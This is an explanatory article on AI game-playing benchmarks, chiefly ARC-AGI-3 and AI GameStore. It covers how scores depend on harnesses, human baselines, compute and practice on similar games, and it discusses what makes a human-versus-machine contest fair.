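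The scoring formula penalises random trial and error. The winner of a 2025 preview competition used a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture, and it explored until something worked. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can think about each move for as long as it likes without losing points.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that nine of ten people finished and another that only two of ten finished.

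The formula uses the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. Those who got stuck earlier don't count, so the standard is quite demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The standard was originally even stricter. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the standard was the second-best of the ten players. If that player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 30, the same 60-action run by a model would score 11% against the second-best player and 25% against the median player.

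### From under 1% to 100%

The official test originally allowed no special harness, because the designers wanted to exclude systems built specifically for these games. The model was told only that it was playing a game and should try to win, and the software carried its replies forward from turn to turn.

With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the builders had not seen either game, so a fairer conclusion is that their harness carried over to some games and not others.

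*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a score of 99% with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The score is for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones and available to anyone building a harness. If the system scored below 80% on a game, it also replayed that game with a stronger model and kept the better result. So we can't compare the 99% directly with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games that month.

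ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results in this table, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those from December:

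| Model | Date | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The adapter contains no information about the games, so it is a general aid. It also makes the test more like the human one, since people remember their reasoning between moves. The results with the adapter are therefore a better measure of what Astra can do. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives every model the same help.

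Astra's results are also a real example of how credit can depend on the order in which advantages are added. ARC Prize tested it at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks. Going from medium to maximum effort raised its score by 24.1 points without the adapter, from 38.6% to 62.7%, but by only 0.2 points with it, from 98.4% to 98.6%. The adapter added 59.8 points at medium effort and 35.9 at maximum. Some of this is because no score can exceed 100%, but a single figure for the contribution of either the adapter or the extra effort would clearly be wrong.

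According to R&D World, in the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average. Trial and error could hardly produce such results. Astra also could not have memorised a sequence of moves, as the Brute did in Atari games, unless the semi-private games had leaked.

Computing is one of two advantages that remain uncontrolled. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session in which they got through about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most $21 per game. They typically spent 7 or 8 minutes on each game.

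Another advantage is practice on similar games. Keeping the test games private stops developers from training on them, but developers could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train on those. The test's designers believe that this kind of training, deliberate or not, weakened their earlier tests, which used still puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in those puzzles without being told the code. Nobody outside the companies can check how much similar material newer models were trained on.

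ARC Prize also runs a competition in which teams build systems specifically for these games. The winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single component. These scores took impressive engineering, but they are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's because the teams knew what kind of test to prepare for.

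### Games that people play for fun

ARC-AGI-3's games are new, but they all use the same small grid, change only when the player acts, and behave predictably. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) wanted a test closer to the full range of games that people invent and enjoy. They collected thousands of popular games from Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam, chose 100 that suited short tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 program simplified versions. People played these versions and asked for corrections until the games worked well. Rebuilding the games avoided copyright problems and made it harder for models to rely on knowledge of the originals.

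In the experiment, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. Many of the models took 20 minutes or more to finish those two minutes of play. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median.

That figure makes the models look more uniformly bad than they were. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, and counted every score below 1% as 1%. A model that reached 30% of the human score on two-thirds of the games and scored below 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 9.7%, but an ordinary average of about 20%. The real results were similar, with the models making almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually scoring between 10% and 30% of the human level on the others.

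Having to plan a second at a time may have hurt the models in fast games. But they did about equally badly in games that needed little timing, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer ones would probably do much better, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen since.

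Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University and one of Canaan's co-authors, argued in 2026 that game-playing AI is still far from general. Designers tailor games to human abilities and common sense, and a program that masters one game may fail when the design changes slightly. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Togelius and his colleagues as saying that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure". Astra's results show that this is no longer true of small turn-based puzzles, but not whether it still holds for large 3D games, where a player may need to act quickly, follow a story and choose their own goals.

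Togelius and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a system would have to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the App Store without training on them, in about the playing time a person needs. These games would vary far more than ARC-AGI-3's. However, popular games also have the most guides online, so a language model could have learned the solution to a game it had never played, as Fable 5 apparently did with Pokémon. Newly released games would therefore make a better test.

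### Does a fair contest need a human-like machine?

Each of these tests leaves some advantage uncontrolled. Canaan and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Of their seven dimensions of fairness, experience and common sense are especially hard to equalise, because people draw on what they have learned outside the game.

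Helping the human instead leads to an absurd result. Suppose the organisers gave Kasparov a spare board and opening tables to match Deep Blue's. If they kept matching its advantages, he would eventually have a copy of Deep Blue, and the same program would choose the moves for both sides.

This is a convincing argument against treating any single match as proof of human-level intelligence, but it is too strict as a standard of fairness. Two human chess players may differ greatly in age, memory and training without anyone calling their game unfair. If the organisers removed every difference that affected the result, each side would win half the time and the outcome would depend only on luck.

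The advantages a researcher needs to control depend on the question. To test whether AlphaStar's strategy was good enough to beat MaNa, a researcher needs to limit its speed and precision, but not its 200 years of practice. To test whether Astra can learn a new puzzle in as few moves as a person, the researcher has to control its preparation, but not its computing bill. Canaan and colleagues agree that unequal contests have value, and observe that researchers often follow a famous win by building systems that rely less on data, human expertise or fast reactions.

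An unfair test can still give a clear result if the unfairness favours the loser. The models in *AI GameStore* had at least ten times as long to think as people did and still scored far lower, so a lack of thinking time can't explain the gap. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was poor evidence about its ability to learn, because the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, while human players could remember theirs.
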